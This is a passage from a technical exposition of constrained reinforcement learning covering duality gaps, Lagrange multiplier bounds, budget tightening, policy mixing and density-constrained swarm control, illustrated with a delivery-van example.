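The van's plot of cost against reward shows why this happens. If a straight line with slope $\lambda$ is lowered until it touches the triangle of achievable points, its height at the budget of 0.2 is $D(\lambda)$. With a slope of 15, the line lies along the upper edge between the slow and fast routes and passes through the best safe policy, whose reward is 5.5. If the upper edge had a dent at the budget, every such line would pass above the best safe policy. The duality gap is the line's height above that policy at the best slope.

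In a finite discounted or finite-horizon CMDP, the achievable combinations of expected reward and cost form a convex set. Linear programming duality then gives strong duality as long as at least one safe policy exists. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves the same for continuous states and actions if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy stays strictly below every budget (Slater's condition).

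The proof treats the safe optimum as a function of the budget and averages the occupancy measures of the best policies for two different budgets. Some policy has the averaged measure, and its reward and cost are the averages of the original two policies' rewards and costs. The safe optimum at the middle budget is therefore at least the average of the other two safe optima, so the function is concave. This isn't obvious from the original problem, because expected reward is not a concave function of the action probabilities.

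The optimal Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda^*$, is the rate at which the safe optimum rises with the budget. For the van, an extra 0.01 of budget raises the safe optimum by 0.15. The existence of a strictly safe policy limits how large $\lambda^*$ can be. If the van must use a deterministic policy, the safe optimum falls to 4 but the best upper bound stays at 5.5. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) proves that this gap vanishes for deterministic policies in some continuous problems.

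Uncertainty about the transition probabilities can also create a gap. In *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) require the constraint to hold for the worst probabilities in a given range, and evaluate the reward under the probabilities in that range that are worst for it. In their example, the agent earns 1 per step in the first of two states but must also spend enough discounted time in the second. One action leads from the first state to the second with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. The worst case is 0.75 for the reward and 0.25 for the constraint.

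With a discount factor of 0.5 and a required total of 0.1, their formulas give a safe optimum of 1.727 and a best dual bound of 1.755. Weak duality still holds, but the bound can certify even the best safe policy at only about 98.4% of the optimum. The gap depends on which policies are allowed. An agent that chose at random, once at the start, whether to always or never take the uncertain action could earn 1.755. In an ordinary CMDP, some memoryless policy would match that agent, but here none does.

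### Long-run averages

For a process that runs indefinitely, one can also measure the average reward and cost per step. Yu, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, prove strong duality for such problems when the process is weakly communicating and has finitely many states and actions. A process is weakly communicating if the agent can travel between any two states, apart from some that it eventually leaves for good under every policy. The theorem requires a safe policy to exist, but not a strictly safe one. They also prove that some Lagrange multiplier attains the lowest bound.

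Earlier proofs relied on stronger assumptions. In Altman's unichain setting, every deterministic policy eventually settles into a single group of states, and the occupancy measures form a polytope. Without the unichain assumption, a memoryless policy may get stuck in any of several parts of the state space, and the set of occupancy measures need not be convex.

Yu and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two states. Staying in the second earns 1 per step. Staying in the first earns nothing, but the agent must do it at least half the time, and a step spent moving between the states counts for neither. Suppose the agent leaves the first state with probability $\epsilon$ and the second with probability $\epsilon/(1-2\epsilon)$. It then meets the requirement exactly and earns

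$$\frac12-\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}.$$

At $\epsilon=0.01$ the reward is about 0.490. Lowering $\epsilon$ brings it closer to the safe optimum of 0.5, but at $\epsilon=0$ the agent never leaves the state it starts in, so no memoryless policy earns exactly 0.5. The dual bound still equals the optimum. With a multiplier of 1, each step spent staying in either state contributes 1, and subtracting the required 0.5 gives $D(1)=0.5$.

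The proof relies on the memoryless policies covering all of the polytope defined by the flow equations, except some points on its boundary. Because they cover the whole interior, their rewards can come arbitrarily close to the linear program's optimum. They also cover every corner, and some corner always maximises the penalised reward. Both sides of the duality equation therefore have the same values as in the linear program. Yu and colleagues leave open whether strong duality over memoryless policies holds in general multichain problems, where the agent may be unable to travel between some regions.

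### Two sources of lost reward

Where strong duality holds, replacing $V^*$ with $D(\lambda^*)$ and then adding and subtracting the Lagrangian splits the reward gap into two parts:

$$V^*-V^\pi=\big[D(\lambda^*)-L(\pi,\lambda^*)\big]+\lambda^*(b-C^\pi).$$

The term in square brackets is the loss from choosing actions that are wrong at the price $\lambda^*$, and it is never negative. The other term is the value of the unused budget at the same price. For the van, with $\lambda^*=15$:

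| Policy | Loss from wrong actions | Value of unused budget | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 2.5 | 3 | 5.5 |
| Slow route | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Wait 60%, fast route 40% | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Slow route 75%, fast route 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The slow route has the same reward gap as the policy that mixes waiting with the fast route. The van on the slow route should use more of its budget, while the van that mixes already uses all of its budget and should stop waiting. A safe policy is optimal exactly when both parts of its reward gap are zero.

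The loss from wrong actions breaks down further by state and action. The performance difference lemma, which Ju and Lan (2024), in *Strongly-polynomial time and validation analysis of policy gradient methods*, use to measure how close a policy is to optimal, gives

$$D(\lambda^*)-L(\pi,\lambda^*)=\sum_{s,a}x^\pi(s,a)\,\big[V_{\lambda^*}(s)-Q_{\lambda^*}(s,a)\big].$$

$V_{\lambda^*}(s)$ is the best penalised total from state $s$, and $Q_{\lambda^*}(s,a)$ is the best such total if the agent takes action $a$ first. The difference between them is the loss each time the agent takes that action, and the occupancy measure $x^\pi(s,a)$ counts how often this happens. Waiting loses 2.5 each time, so a van that waits on 60% of trips loses an average of 1.5 per trip. In the earlier dead-end example, entering the absorbing state loses 100 and an entry at step 10 counts as 0.90 of a visit, so the loss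 is about 90. A designer can use this sum to find which decisions account for most of the lost reward.

When $\lambda$ differs from $\lambda^*$, the parts of the split add up to the certified gap, $D(\lambda)-V^\pi$, instead of the true gap. For the slow route at $\lambda=20$, the whole gap of 2 is unused budget. At $\lambda=0$, the whole gap of 6 is attributed to a wrong action because the van did not take the fast route, even though that route would have been unsafe. The split is therefore a useful diagnosis only when $\lambda$ is close to $\lambda^*$.

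### When the solver is only approximately right

The upper bound requires the true maximum of the Lagrangian, $D(\lambda)$. An approximate solver may return a lower value, and using it in place of $D(\lambda)$ can produce a false certificate. Suppose a solver misses the slow route at $\lambda=20$. Waiting and the fast route both have a Lagrangian of 4, so the solver returns 4 instead of 6. The slow route earns a reward of 4, equal to the returned value, so it would appear to be optimal.

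One can check a proposed bound without trusting the solver. Let $v$ be any function of the state that satisfies

$$v(s)\ \ge\ r(s,a)-\lambda c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

for every state and action. Applying the inequality repeatedly along the path of any policy shows that $v(s)$ is at least that policy's penalised total from $s$. Hence

$$V^*\le\lambda b+\sum_s\mu(s)\,v(s).$$

Ju and Lan prove a result that leads to such a bound from any policy $\pi'$ that the solver returns. Let $g$ be the largest improvement in the penalised total, in any state, from changing the action once and then following $\pi'$ again. In the terms used here, their result says that

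$$D(\lambda)\le L(\pi',\lambda)+\frac{g}{1-\gamma}.$$

This works because adding $g/(1-\gamma)$ to the penalised value of $\pi'$ in every state gives a function that passes the check above. When the solver returned waiting at $\lambda=20$, switching to the slow route would have improved the total by 2, so $g=2$. The van makes only one trip, so $\gamma=0$ and the corrected bound is $4+2=6$, the true value of $D(20)$.

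The correction can be large in long problems. With $\gamma=0.99$, an improvement of 0.01 in some state adds 1 to the bound. The correction also depends on the state with the largest improvement, even if the agent rarely visits it, and finding that maximum may be intractable in continuous spaces. Ju and Lan show how to estimate their measure from samples, but the bound is then subject to estimation error. They note that people usually compare reinforcement learning algorithms with each other or with a baseline, without a certificate of optimality.

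Some solvers change the problem but keep the bound valid. Lu and colleagues add a bonus of $\tau$ times the entropy of the action probabilities, which makes the best policy unique for each $\lambda$. The bonus is never negative, so the exact maximum with the bonus is at least $D(\lambda)$. With $|A|$ actions, it exceeds $D(\lambda)$ by at most $\tau\ln|A|/(1-\gamma)$. For the van at $\lambda=15$ and $\tau=0.1$, the bound rises from 5.5 to about 5.57.

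### When the policy class is too small

A neural network can represent only some policies, and a solver that searches only those computes a restricted dual function, $D_\theta(\lambda)$. This function is an upper bound on the reward of any safe policy the network can represent, but a safe policy outside that class may earn more. For example, suppose the van's controller cannot select the slow route. The lowest value of $D_\theta$ is then 4, at $\lambda = 20$. The van can earn 4 safely by waiting on 60% of trips and taking the fast route on the rest. This is the best safe policy for that controller, but it earns only 73% of the true safe optimum.

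Paternain and colleagues limit the size of this error. They assume that for every policy, the class contains one whose action probabilities differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in total in each state. If $R$ bounds the size of the rewards and $B$ the size of the costs, then

$$V^*-\big(R+\|\lambda_\varepsilon\|_1B\big)\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\ \le\ \min_{\lambda\ge0}D_\theta(\lambda)\ \le\ V^*,$$

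where $\lambda_\varepsilon$ holds the best prices for slightly tighter budgets and $\|\lambda_\varepsilon\|_1$ is their sum. The restricted dual value is therefore close to the safe optimum if $\varepsilon$ is small enough, but it approaches from below. To turn it into an upper bound, one has to add the error term, which requires knowing $\varepsilon$ and the prices. With $R=B=1$, $\gamma=0.99$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and a price of 15, the term is 16, in a problem where no policy can earn more than 100.

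The assumption is also hard to satisfy. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that commonly used networks cannot approximate every policy, because they mostly output only the mean of a distribution and sometimes its variance. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) makes a similar assumption to prove an "almost-zero duality gap" for risk-averse constraints. For log-linear policies, a simpler class, the algorithm of Lu and colleagues reaches an accuracy of $\epsilon$ only if the error due to the class is at most of order $\epsilon^4$. The earlier results they list require this error to be at most of an order between $\epsilon^6$ and $\epsilon^{16}$. For an accuracy of 0.1, ignoring constants, the error can be at most 0.0001 for their algorithm and $10^{-16}$ for the strictest earlier result.

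Paternain and colleagues tested both kinds of error in a grid world where an agent could reach its goal by either of two bridges. The shorter route crossed an unsafe bridge, which the agent had to avoid with 99% probability. When a shortest-path algorithm found the exact best policy for each value of the Lagrange multiplier, the duality gap effectively vanished. When a single policy gradient step replaced the exact solution, the gap shrank more slowly, though the agent still learned to take the safe bridge. They then grouped the grid cells and required the agent to behave the same way throughout each group. The gap grew with the size of the groups, and with very large groups the agent could not learn a successful policy at all.

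## Staying below the budget and mixing with a safer policy

A policy that maximises the penalised reward can break the budget, as the fast route does at $\lambda=15$. A policy planned with slightly wrong transition probabilities can also exceed its planned cost. A designer can guard against this by planning with a smaller budget than the real one, or can repair a policy afterwards by following a more cautious policy some of the time. Both methods give up reward, and the loss can be bounded in both cases using a strictly safe policy, whose expected cost is below the budget by a safety margin $m>0$ and whose reward is $V_0$. For the van, waiting has a margin of 0.2 and a reward of 0, while the slow route has a margin of 0.1 and a reward of 4.

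### How the safe optimum depends on the budget

Write $V^*(b)$ for the safe optimum with budget $b$. The proof of strong duality by Paternain and colleagues averages the occupancy measures of the best policies for two budgets $b_1$ and $b_2$. With any weight $w$ between 0 and 1 in place of a plain average, the same argument gives

$$V^*\big((1-w)b_1+wb_2\big)\ \ge\ (1-w)V^*(b_1)+wV^*(b_2).$$

The safe optimum is therefore a concave function of the budget, so each further cut to the budget lowers the safe optimum by at least as much as the previous cut of the same size. Cutting the van's budget from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers the safe optimum by 1.5, from 5.5 to 4. Cutting the budget from 0.1 to 0 lowers the safe optimum by 4, from 4 to 0.

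The argument requires randomised policies. If the van always has to pick the same action, its best safe reward jumps from 0 to 4 when the budget reaches 0.1. Lowering the budget even slightly from 0.1 would then reduce that reward from 4 to 0.

### Planning with a smaller budget

If the estimated cost of a policy is wrong by at most $\Delta$, the planner can keep the true cost within the budget $b$ by accepting only policies with an estimated cost of at most $b-\Delta$. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022) tighten the constraint this way in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* when they estimate the transition probabilities from a simulator and the final policy must meet the constraint exactly.

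To see how much reward this can lose, assume that $\Delta\le m$. Give the strictly safe policy a weight of $\Delta/m$ and the best policy for the full budget the remaining weight. The mixture costs at most

$$\Big(1-\frac{\Delta}{m}\Big)b+\frac{\Delta}{m}(b-m)=b-\Delta,$$

so it meets the smaller budget. Its reward is $V^*(b)-\frac{\Delta}{m}(V^*(b)-V_0)$, and the best policy for the smaller budget earns at least this much. Hence

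$$V^*(b)-V^*(b-\Delta)\ \le\ \frac{\Delta}{m}\,\big(V^*(b)-V_0\big).$$

The mixture is needed only to prove that a good policy exists within the smaller budget. The planner doesn't have to carry out the mixture, and can find the best such policy by solving the linear program with budget $b-\Delta$.

With $\Delta=0.05$, the van's best policy takes the slow route on 87.5% of trips and the fast route on the rest. It earns 4.75, which is 0.75 less than before. With waiting as the strictly safe policy, the bound on this loss is $\frac{0.05}{0.2}\times5.5=1.375$. With the slow route it is $\frac{0.05}{0.1}\times1.5=0.75$, exactly the true loss. The inequality holds for every strictly safe policy, so one can use whichever gives the lowest bound. The slow route gives a lower bound than waiting, even with half the margin, because it gives up less reward per unit of margin. However, it only works for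 cuts of up to 0.1, and larger cuts need waiting as the safe policy.

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) states a similar bound for problems with $H$ steps and rewards between 0 and 1. In the notation used here, the loss is at most $\Delta H/m$. This bound replaces $V^*-V_0$ with $H$, the most any policy could earn, so it is looser but can be computed without knowing $V^*$ or $V_0$. The van could earn at most 10, which would give a bound of 2.5.

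The bound from mixing with the waiting policy is sometimes exact. If the van can only wait or take the fast route, the safe optimum is $20b$ for budgets up to 0.5. Cutting the budget from 0.2 to 0.15 lowers the optimum from 4 to 3, and this loss equals the bound, $\frac{0.05}{0.2}\times4=1$. The same happens with any two actions whose costs lie on either side of the budget, if the higher-cost action earns more. A better general bound would therefore need more information than $\Delta$, $m$, $V^*$ and $V_0$.

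### A limit on the Lagrange multiplier

The margin also limits the optimal Lagrange multiplier. Under strong duality, $D(\lambda^*)=V^*$, and $D(\lambda^*)$ is at least the Lagrangian of every policy. The Lagrangian of the strictly safe policy is $V_0+\lambda^*m$, so

$$V_0+\lambda^*m\le V^*\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \lambda^*\le\frac{V^*-V_0}{m}.$$

For the van, waiting gives a limit of 27.5. The slow route gives 15, the exact value.

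This limits the range of $\lambda$ that a solver must search. The safe optimum is usually unknown at that stage, but any upper bound on it can be used instead. Without a budget the van can earn 10, so waiting limits $\lambda^*$ to 50 and the slow route limits it to 60. Once the solver has found $D(20)=6$, the slow route lowers the limit to $(6-4)/0.1=20$.

Vaswani and colleagues apply the argument to the policy with the largest safety margin, called the Slater margin $\zeta$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, discounted totals lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, so $\lambda^*\le 1/((1-\gamma)\zeta)$. They set their own limit slightly more than twice as high to allow for estimation errors. Recent algorithms limit the multiplier in much the same way. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (Saxena and Aggarwal, 2026) sets the cap at $4R/((1-\gamma)m)$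 or higher, where $R$ bounds the size of the rewards and $m$ is a margin that some policy always reaches. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) sets it at $2H/m$.

The multiplier in turn limits the loss from a smaller budget on both sides. If $\lambda^*(b)$ denotes the optimal multiplier for budget $b$, then

$$\Delta\,\lambda^*(b)\ \le\ V^*(b)-V^*(b-\Delta)\ \le\ \Delta\,\lambda^*(b-\Delta).$$

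Cutting the van's budget by 0.15 raises its multiplier from 15 to 40, so the loss in reward must be between 0.15 × 15 = 2.25 and 0.15 × 40 = 6. The actual loss is 3.5.

Estimation errors can double the effective reduction in the budget. The best policy for the real budget may appear to exceed it by $\Delta$, while planning uses a budget of only $b-\Delta$. Vaswani and colleagues therefore compare the estimated problem at two budgets $2\Delta$ apart and bound this part of the loss by $2\Delta\lambda^*$, where $\lambda^*$ is the multiplier for the tighter budget.

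### Repairing a policy that costs too much

Now suppose a policy $\pi$ exceeds the budget by $v$. If the agent follows the strictly safe policy with probability $w$ and $\pi$ otherwise, its expected cost is

$$(1-w)(b+v)+w(b-m)=b+v-w(v+m).$$

This is within the budget when $w\ge v/(v+m)$. The smallest such weight uses the whole budget and gives a reward of

$$V^{\text{mix}}=\frac{m\,V^\pi+v\,V_0}{v+m}.$$

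Anyone who knows both rewards, or lower bounds on them, has a reward floor for the mixture without knowing the safe optimum. If $\pi$ is also known to earn at least $V^*-\varepsilon$, the formula limits the reward gap:

$$V^*-V^{\text{mix}}\ \le\ \frac{m\,\varepsilon+v\,(V^*-V_0)}{v+m}.$$

The fast route exceeds the van's budget by 0.3, and waiting stays 0.2 below it. To stay within budget, a mixture of the two must put a weight of at least $0.3/0.5=0.6$ on waiting, and at that weight it earns 4. The slow route is only 0.1 below the budget, so mixing with it instead requires a larger weight, $0.3/0.4=0.75$. That mixture still earns more, 5.5, which is the safe optimum, because the slow route brings in reward too.

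A repair can also turn relaxed feasibility into strict feasibility. The van that takes each route half the time earns 7 and exceeds the budget by 0.1. Waiting on one trip in three brings its cost down to 0.2 and leaves a reward of 4.67. In general, if a policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the safe optimum and exceeds the budget by at most $\varepsilon$, the repaired policy's reward gap is at most

$$\varepsilon\left(1+\frac{V^*-V_0}{m}\right).$$

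The weight is safe only if the designer does not underestimate $v$ or overestimate $m$. Mistakes in the other direction reduce the reward. If the designer knows only that waiting has a margin of at least 0.1, the van has to wait on 75% of trips instead of 60%. It then earns 2.5 and uses 0.125 of its budget.

With several budgets, the weight must be large enough to meet all of them, so it is the largest $v_i/(v_i+m_i)$ among the budgets that the policy exceeds. If each budget $i$ is cut by $\Delta_i$, the corresponding weight is the largest $\Delta_i/m_i$.

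Mixing requires no further planning, but the agent needs a strictly safe policy that it can follow. Planning with a smaller budget requires a solver, but the strictly safe policy only has to exist. The van loses reward under a smaller budget because part of the real budget goes unused, and under mixing because it sometimes waits, which is a wrong action at the optimal multiplier.

### Why one should not average action probabilities

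The delivery van makes one choice per trip, so choosing a policy at random is the same as choosing an action at random. The two can differ in problems with several choices in sequence. Suppose a van chooses between a main road and a mountain road, and if it takes the mountain road, it then chooses whether to fit snow chains. Driving on the mountain road without chains has a cost of 1, everything else has a cost of 0, and the budget is again 0.2. Policy A always takes the mountain road and fits chains, so its cost is 0. Policy B takes the mountain road on one trip in a hundred and never fits chains, so its cost is 0.01.

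If the driver tosses a coin before each trip and then follows A or B to the end, the expected cost is 0.005. If the driver averages the two policies' action probabilities in each state, the van takes the mountain road on 50.5% of trips and drives without chains on half of those. The expected cost is then 0.2525, which exceeds the budget even though both policies are far below it. The cost rises because averaging combines A's choice of road with B's choice about chains, a combination that neither policy often produces.

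Averaging occupancy measures avoids the problem. Let $d(s)$ and $d_0(s)$ be the expected visits to state $s$ under $\pi$ and the strictly safe policy $\pi_0$. The policy that belongs to the averaged measure is

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(a\mid s)=\frac{(1-w)\,d(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)+w\,d_0(s)\,\pi_0(a\mid s)}{(1-w)\,d(s)+w\,d_0(s)}.$$

Each policy is now weighted by how often it visits the state. Policy A accounts for about 99% of the visits to the mountain road, so the van fits chains on about 99% of them, and the expected cost is again 0.005. With a finite horizon, the formula applies separately at each step.

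In *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) define their mixture through occupancy measures. Liu, Zhou and colleagues draw one of two policies at random and point out that a single policy can earn the same reward. Vaswani and colleagues write the policy their algorithm returns as $\frac1T\sum_t\hat\pi_t$. This must mean drawing one of the policies at random rather than averaging their action probabilities, because they take the reward and cost of the returned policy to be the averages of the individual policies' totals.

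Drawing one of the two policies at random at the start of a run also works for a limit on the chance of failure during the run, because the mixture's failure probability is the weighted average of the two policies' probabilities. Replacing the draw with a memoryless policy can change that probability, because occupancy measures record only expected visits. Neither kind of mixture helps if every run must stay within the budget. A van that waits on 60% of trips still takes the fast route on the others, at a cost of 0.5.

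### The mixing argument in a bandit problem

*Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues, 2020) gives the simplest published version of the argument. In a bandit problem, an agent faces the same decision repeatedly while it learns the reward and cost of each action. Here the agent knows one strictly safe action and its cost $c_0$, and its policy must have an expected cost of at most $\tau$ in every round. Because it is unsure of the other actions' costs, it adds a margin for error to its estimates and considers only policies whose cost under these higher estimates is at most $\tau$.

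The best safe policy may fail this test. The proof therefore mixes it with the safe action and gives it the largest weight $\eta$ that passes. If its inflated cost is $\tilde c$, then

$$(1-\eta)c_0+\eta\,\tilde c=\tau,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \eta=\frac{\tau-c_0}{\tilde c-c_0}.$$

The true cost of the best safe policy is at most $\tau$, so $\tilde c\le\tau+e$, where $e$ is the largest possible overestimate. With $m=\tau-c_0$, this gives $\eta\ge m/(m+e)$, which is the repair formula with an apparent excess over the budget in place of a real one. Because rewards are nonnegative, the mixture earns at least a fraction $m/(m+e)$ of the best safe policy's reward.

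Suppose the van's best policy appears to cost 0.25 instead of 0.2, and waiting is the known safe action. Then $\eta=0.8$ and the mixture earns 4.4. The bound for cutting the whole budget by 0.05, also based on waiting, guarantees only $5.5-1.375=4.125$. The budget cut is stricter because it applies the full allowance to every policy, even waiting, whose cost is known exactly.

The agent never has to compute or play this mixture. Among the policies that pass the test, it picks the one with the highest estimated reward after adding an allowance for error to the reward as well. The mixture shows that this inflated reward is at least the safe optimum if the reward allowance is large enough. Pacchiano and colleagues set the allowance to $1+2/m$ times a standard confidence width, for rewards and costs between 0 and 1. Kitamura and colleagues extend the argument to problems with many steps, as do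 Liu, Zhou and colleagues. The algorithm in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) does play mixtures when necessary.

Pacchiano and colleagues also give a formula for the best weights when two actions lie on either side of the budget. The lower-cost action gets weight $(c_2-\tau)/(c_2-c_1)$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the lower and higher costs. For waiting and the fast route, this is $0.3/0.5=0.6$, as before. A later line of their proof swaps the two weights. With the swapped weights, the van would wait on only 40% of trips and have an average cost of 0.3, which is over the budget of 0.2.

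### What happens when the margin is small

Suppose parcels can also break at the depot, so that waiting has a cost of $0.2-m$, and the only other option is the fast route. The table gives the best safe policy for the full budget and then its reward after a cut of 0.05:

| Margin of waiting | Trips spent waiting | Reward, full budget | Reward, budget cut by 0.05 | Share of reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
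| 0.2 | 60% | 4 | 3 | 25% |
| 0.1 | 75% | 2.5 | 1.25 | 50% |
| 0.06 | 83% | 1.67 | 0.28 | 83% |
| 0.05 | 86% | 1.43 | 0 | 100% |

The share of reward lost is $\Delta/m$, so the same reduction in the budget loses a quarter of the reward in the first row and all of it in the last. If the margin were smaller than 0.05, no policy would meet the reduced budget.

Vaswani and colleagues show that small errors in the estimated cost can have the same effect. An error of $\varepsilon'$ can make the best policy look unsafe, which reduces the reward by about $\varepsilon'/((1-\gamma)\zeta)$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and an error of 0.01, the loss is 1 for a Slater margin of 1 and 10 for a margin of 0.1, in a problem where no policy can earn more than 100. In the bandit problem, the reward allowance is 11 times the confidence width for a margin of 0.2 and 201 times for a margin of 0.01. Kitamura and colleagues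 note that all existing algorithms that stay safe throughout learning have guarantees that weaken in proportion to $1/m$, and that nobody knows whether this is unavoidable.

Both methods fail when there is no margin. If waiting has a cost of exactly 0.2, any cut to the budget leaves no feasible policy, and the repair formula puts all the weight on waiting. The safe optimum is then 0, and every Lagrange multiplier from about 33.3 upwards gives exactly that value, so the multiplier has no upper limit.

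## Computing a safe policy together with a reward floor

Cutting the budget and mixing policies both rely on a strictly safe policy. El Chamie and Açıkmeşe build a safe policy from scratch, using a calculation that also produces a reward floor for it. Their constraint caps the probability of being in each state at every step.

If all vehicles in a swarm follow the same policy, the probability that a vehicle is in a cell equals the expected share of the swarm in that cell. In a small swarm, the actual share can be well above the cap. If 20 vehicles move independently and each is in a cell with probability 0.05, the expected number in that cell is one, but two or more will be there about 26% of the time.

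Research on such limits is older. *Safety Control of Completely Observed Markov Chains* (Arapostathis, Kumar and Tangirala, 2000) appeared 15 years earlier. *Control Design for Markov Chains under Safety Constraints* (Arvelo and Martins, 2012) describes a series of papers in which Arapostathis and others put upper and lower bounds on the state probabilities and look for starting distributions that keep the probabilities within those bounds. *On optimal control of Markov chains with safety constraint* also requires optimality.

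### Rules that are safe from every admissible start

Let $p_t(s)$ be the probability of being in state $s$ at step $t$, and $d(s)$ the cap on it. A decision rule $\pi_t$ gives the action probabilities in every state at step $t$. Together with the transition probabilities it determines a matrix $M(\pi_t)$, whose entry for $s'$ and $s$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$:

$$M(\pi_t)_{s's}=\sum_a\pi_t(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a),\qquad p_{t+1}=M(\pi_t)\,p_t.$$

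Each vehicle moves at random, but the distribution changes in a completely predictable way.

Call a distribution admissible if it respects every cap, and let $X$ be the set of all admissible distributions. El Chamie and Açıkmeşe use only decision rules that turn every admissible distribution into another admissible one:

$$\mathcal C=\{\pi:\ M(\pi)\,p\le d\ \text{ for every } p\in X\}.$$

A policy made of such rules stays within the caps at every step from any admissible start, so the designer doesn't need to know where the vehicles begin.

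The definition contains infinitely many conditions, one for each $p$ in $X$. To reduce them, take one destination $s'$ and ask how much of the swarm could arrive there at once. The worst case fills the states whose occupants are most likely to move to $s'$, each up to its cap, until the whole swarm is used up. A rule passes if this worst-case inflow is at most $d(s')$. By linear programming duality, it passes exactly when there are a number $z$ and non-negative numbers $k(s)$ such that

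$$z+k(s)\ge M(\pi)_{s's}\ \text{ for every } s,\qquad z+\sum_s d(s)\,k(s)\le d(s').$$

One direction is easy to check. For any admissible $p$, the inflow is at most $\sum_s (z+k(s))\,p(s)$. Since the probabilities add up to 1 and none exceeds its cap, this sum is at most $z+\sum_s d(s)k(s)$, which is at most $d(s')$. El Chamie and Açıkmeşe take the full equivalence from *Convex Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Density Safety Constraints* (Açıkmeşe, Demir and Harris, 2015). Since $M(\pi)$ is linear in the action probabilities, a finite list of linear inequalities now describes $\mathcal C$.

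### Choosing the rules backward in time

Ordinary backward induction fails here because the caps make the best decision in one state depend on the decisions in others. El Chamie and Açıkmeşe still work backward in time, but they choose each decision rule for the worst state distribution that the caps allow.

Suppose there are $H$ steps, with decisions at all but the last. The calculation starts from the final rewards, $U_H=r_H$. At each earlier step it picks

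$$\hat\pi_t\in\arg\max_{\pi\in\mathcal C}\ \min_{p\in X}\ p\cdot\big(r_t(\pi)+M(\pi)^{\top}U_{t+1}\big),$$

where $r_t(\pi)$ lists the expected immediate reward in each state. It then sets

$$U_t=r_t(\hat\pi_t)+M(\hat\pi_t)^{\top}U_{t+1}.$$

The entry $U_t(s)$ is the expected reward from step $t$ onward for a vehicle in state $s$.

A maximum over a minimum is not yet a linear program, but the inner minimum is simple. The worst admissible distribution puts as much of the swarm as possible in the state with the lowest value, then in the next lowest, and so on. With values 1, 2 and 6 and caps 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the minimum is $0.5\times1+0.4\times2+0.1\times6=1.9$. Duality gives the same number as a maximum:

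$$\min_{p\in X}p\cdot U=\max_{z,\;y\ge0}\Big\{z-\sum_s d(s)\,y(s)\ :\ z-y(s)\le U(s)\ \text{for every } s\Big\}.$$

In the example, $z=6$ and $y=(5,4,0)$ give $6-2.5-1.6=1.9$. The solver can now maximise over $z$, $y$ and the decision rule together, so each step needs one linear program. With nine states and five actions, this program has about 145 unknowns.

### Why the floor holds

Let $J_t(p)$ be the most reward that any safe policy can earn from step $t$ onward if the distribution at that step is $p$. El Chamie and Açıkmeşe prove by induction that

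$$J_t(p)\ge p\cdot U_t\qquad\text{for every admissible } p.$$

At the last step the two sides are equal. Now suppose that the inequality holds at step $t+1$. The best safe policy can choose any rule that keeps the next distribution within the caps, and $\hat\pi_t$ is one of these. Hence

$$J_t(p)\ \ge\ p\cdot r_t(\hat\pi_t)+J_{t+1}\big(M(\hat\pi_t)p\big)\ \ge\ p\cdot r_t(\hat\pi_t)+\big(M(\hat\pi_t)p\big)\cdot U_{t+1}\ =\ p\cdot U_t.$$

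The second inequality uses the induction hypothesis, which applies because $M(\hat\pi_t)p$ is admissible. The safe optimum for the actual starting distribution $p_1$ is therefore at least $p_1\cdot U_1$.

The recursion for $U_t$ adds up exactly what the computed policy earns, so $p_1\cdot U_1$ is that policy's expected reward, not just a lower bound on it. The inequality then means only that the best safe policy earns at least as much as this safe policy. If the starting distribution is unknown, the useful floor is the minimum of $p\cdot U_1$ over all admissible starting distributions, which the same greedy calculation provides.

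Neither number bounds the reward gap, because the proof gives no upper bound on $J_1$. The method can lose reward in two ways. A rule outside $\mathcal C$ might be safe for the distribution that arises and earn more. Even within $\mathcal C$, the method can lose reward because it assumes the worst distribution at every step, even if its earlier rules would never produce that distribution.

### Moving towards the unconstrained policy

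The max-min problem often has many solutions. If all the caps are 1, they exclude nothing, and the worst distribution puts every vehicle in the state with the lowest value. A rule is then optimal if it maximizes that lowest value, so vehicles in other states may act badly as long as their values don't fall below it.

El Chamie and Açıkmeşe therefore compute the best policy without caps and, at each step, choose the max-min solution closest to that policy's rule for the step. When all caps are 1, the unconstrained rule is itself a max-min solution, so the method returns the unconstrained optimum.

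When the caps bind, the permitted rule closest to the unconstrained one may not earn the most. Suppose three actions in a state are worth 10, 9 and 0, and a cap allows the first at most 10% of the time. The unconstrained rule always takes the first action. The closest permitted rule by Euclidean distance splits the other 90% equally between the second and third actions, for an average of 5.05. Taking the second action for all of that 90% would earn 9.1. If another state with a lower value determines the worst case, both rules solve the max-min problem, and the projection gives the one that earns less. A designer could instead choose the max-min solution with the highest expected reward under a plausible distribution, which is another linear program.

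The projection also changes $U_t$, which in turn changes the choices at earlier steps. The designer has to compute the floor from the projected rules, and the theorem does not guarantee that this floor will be higher than before.

### The swarm simulation

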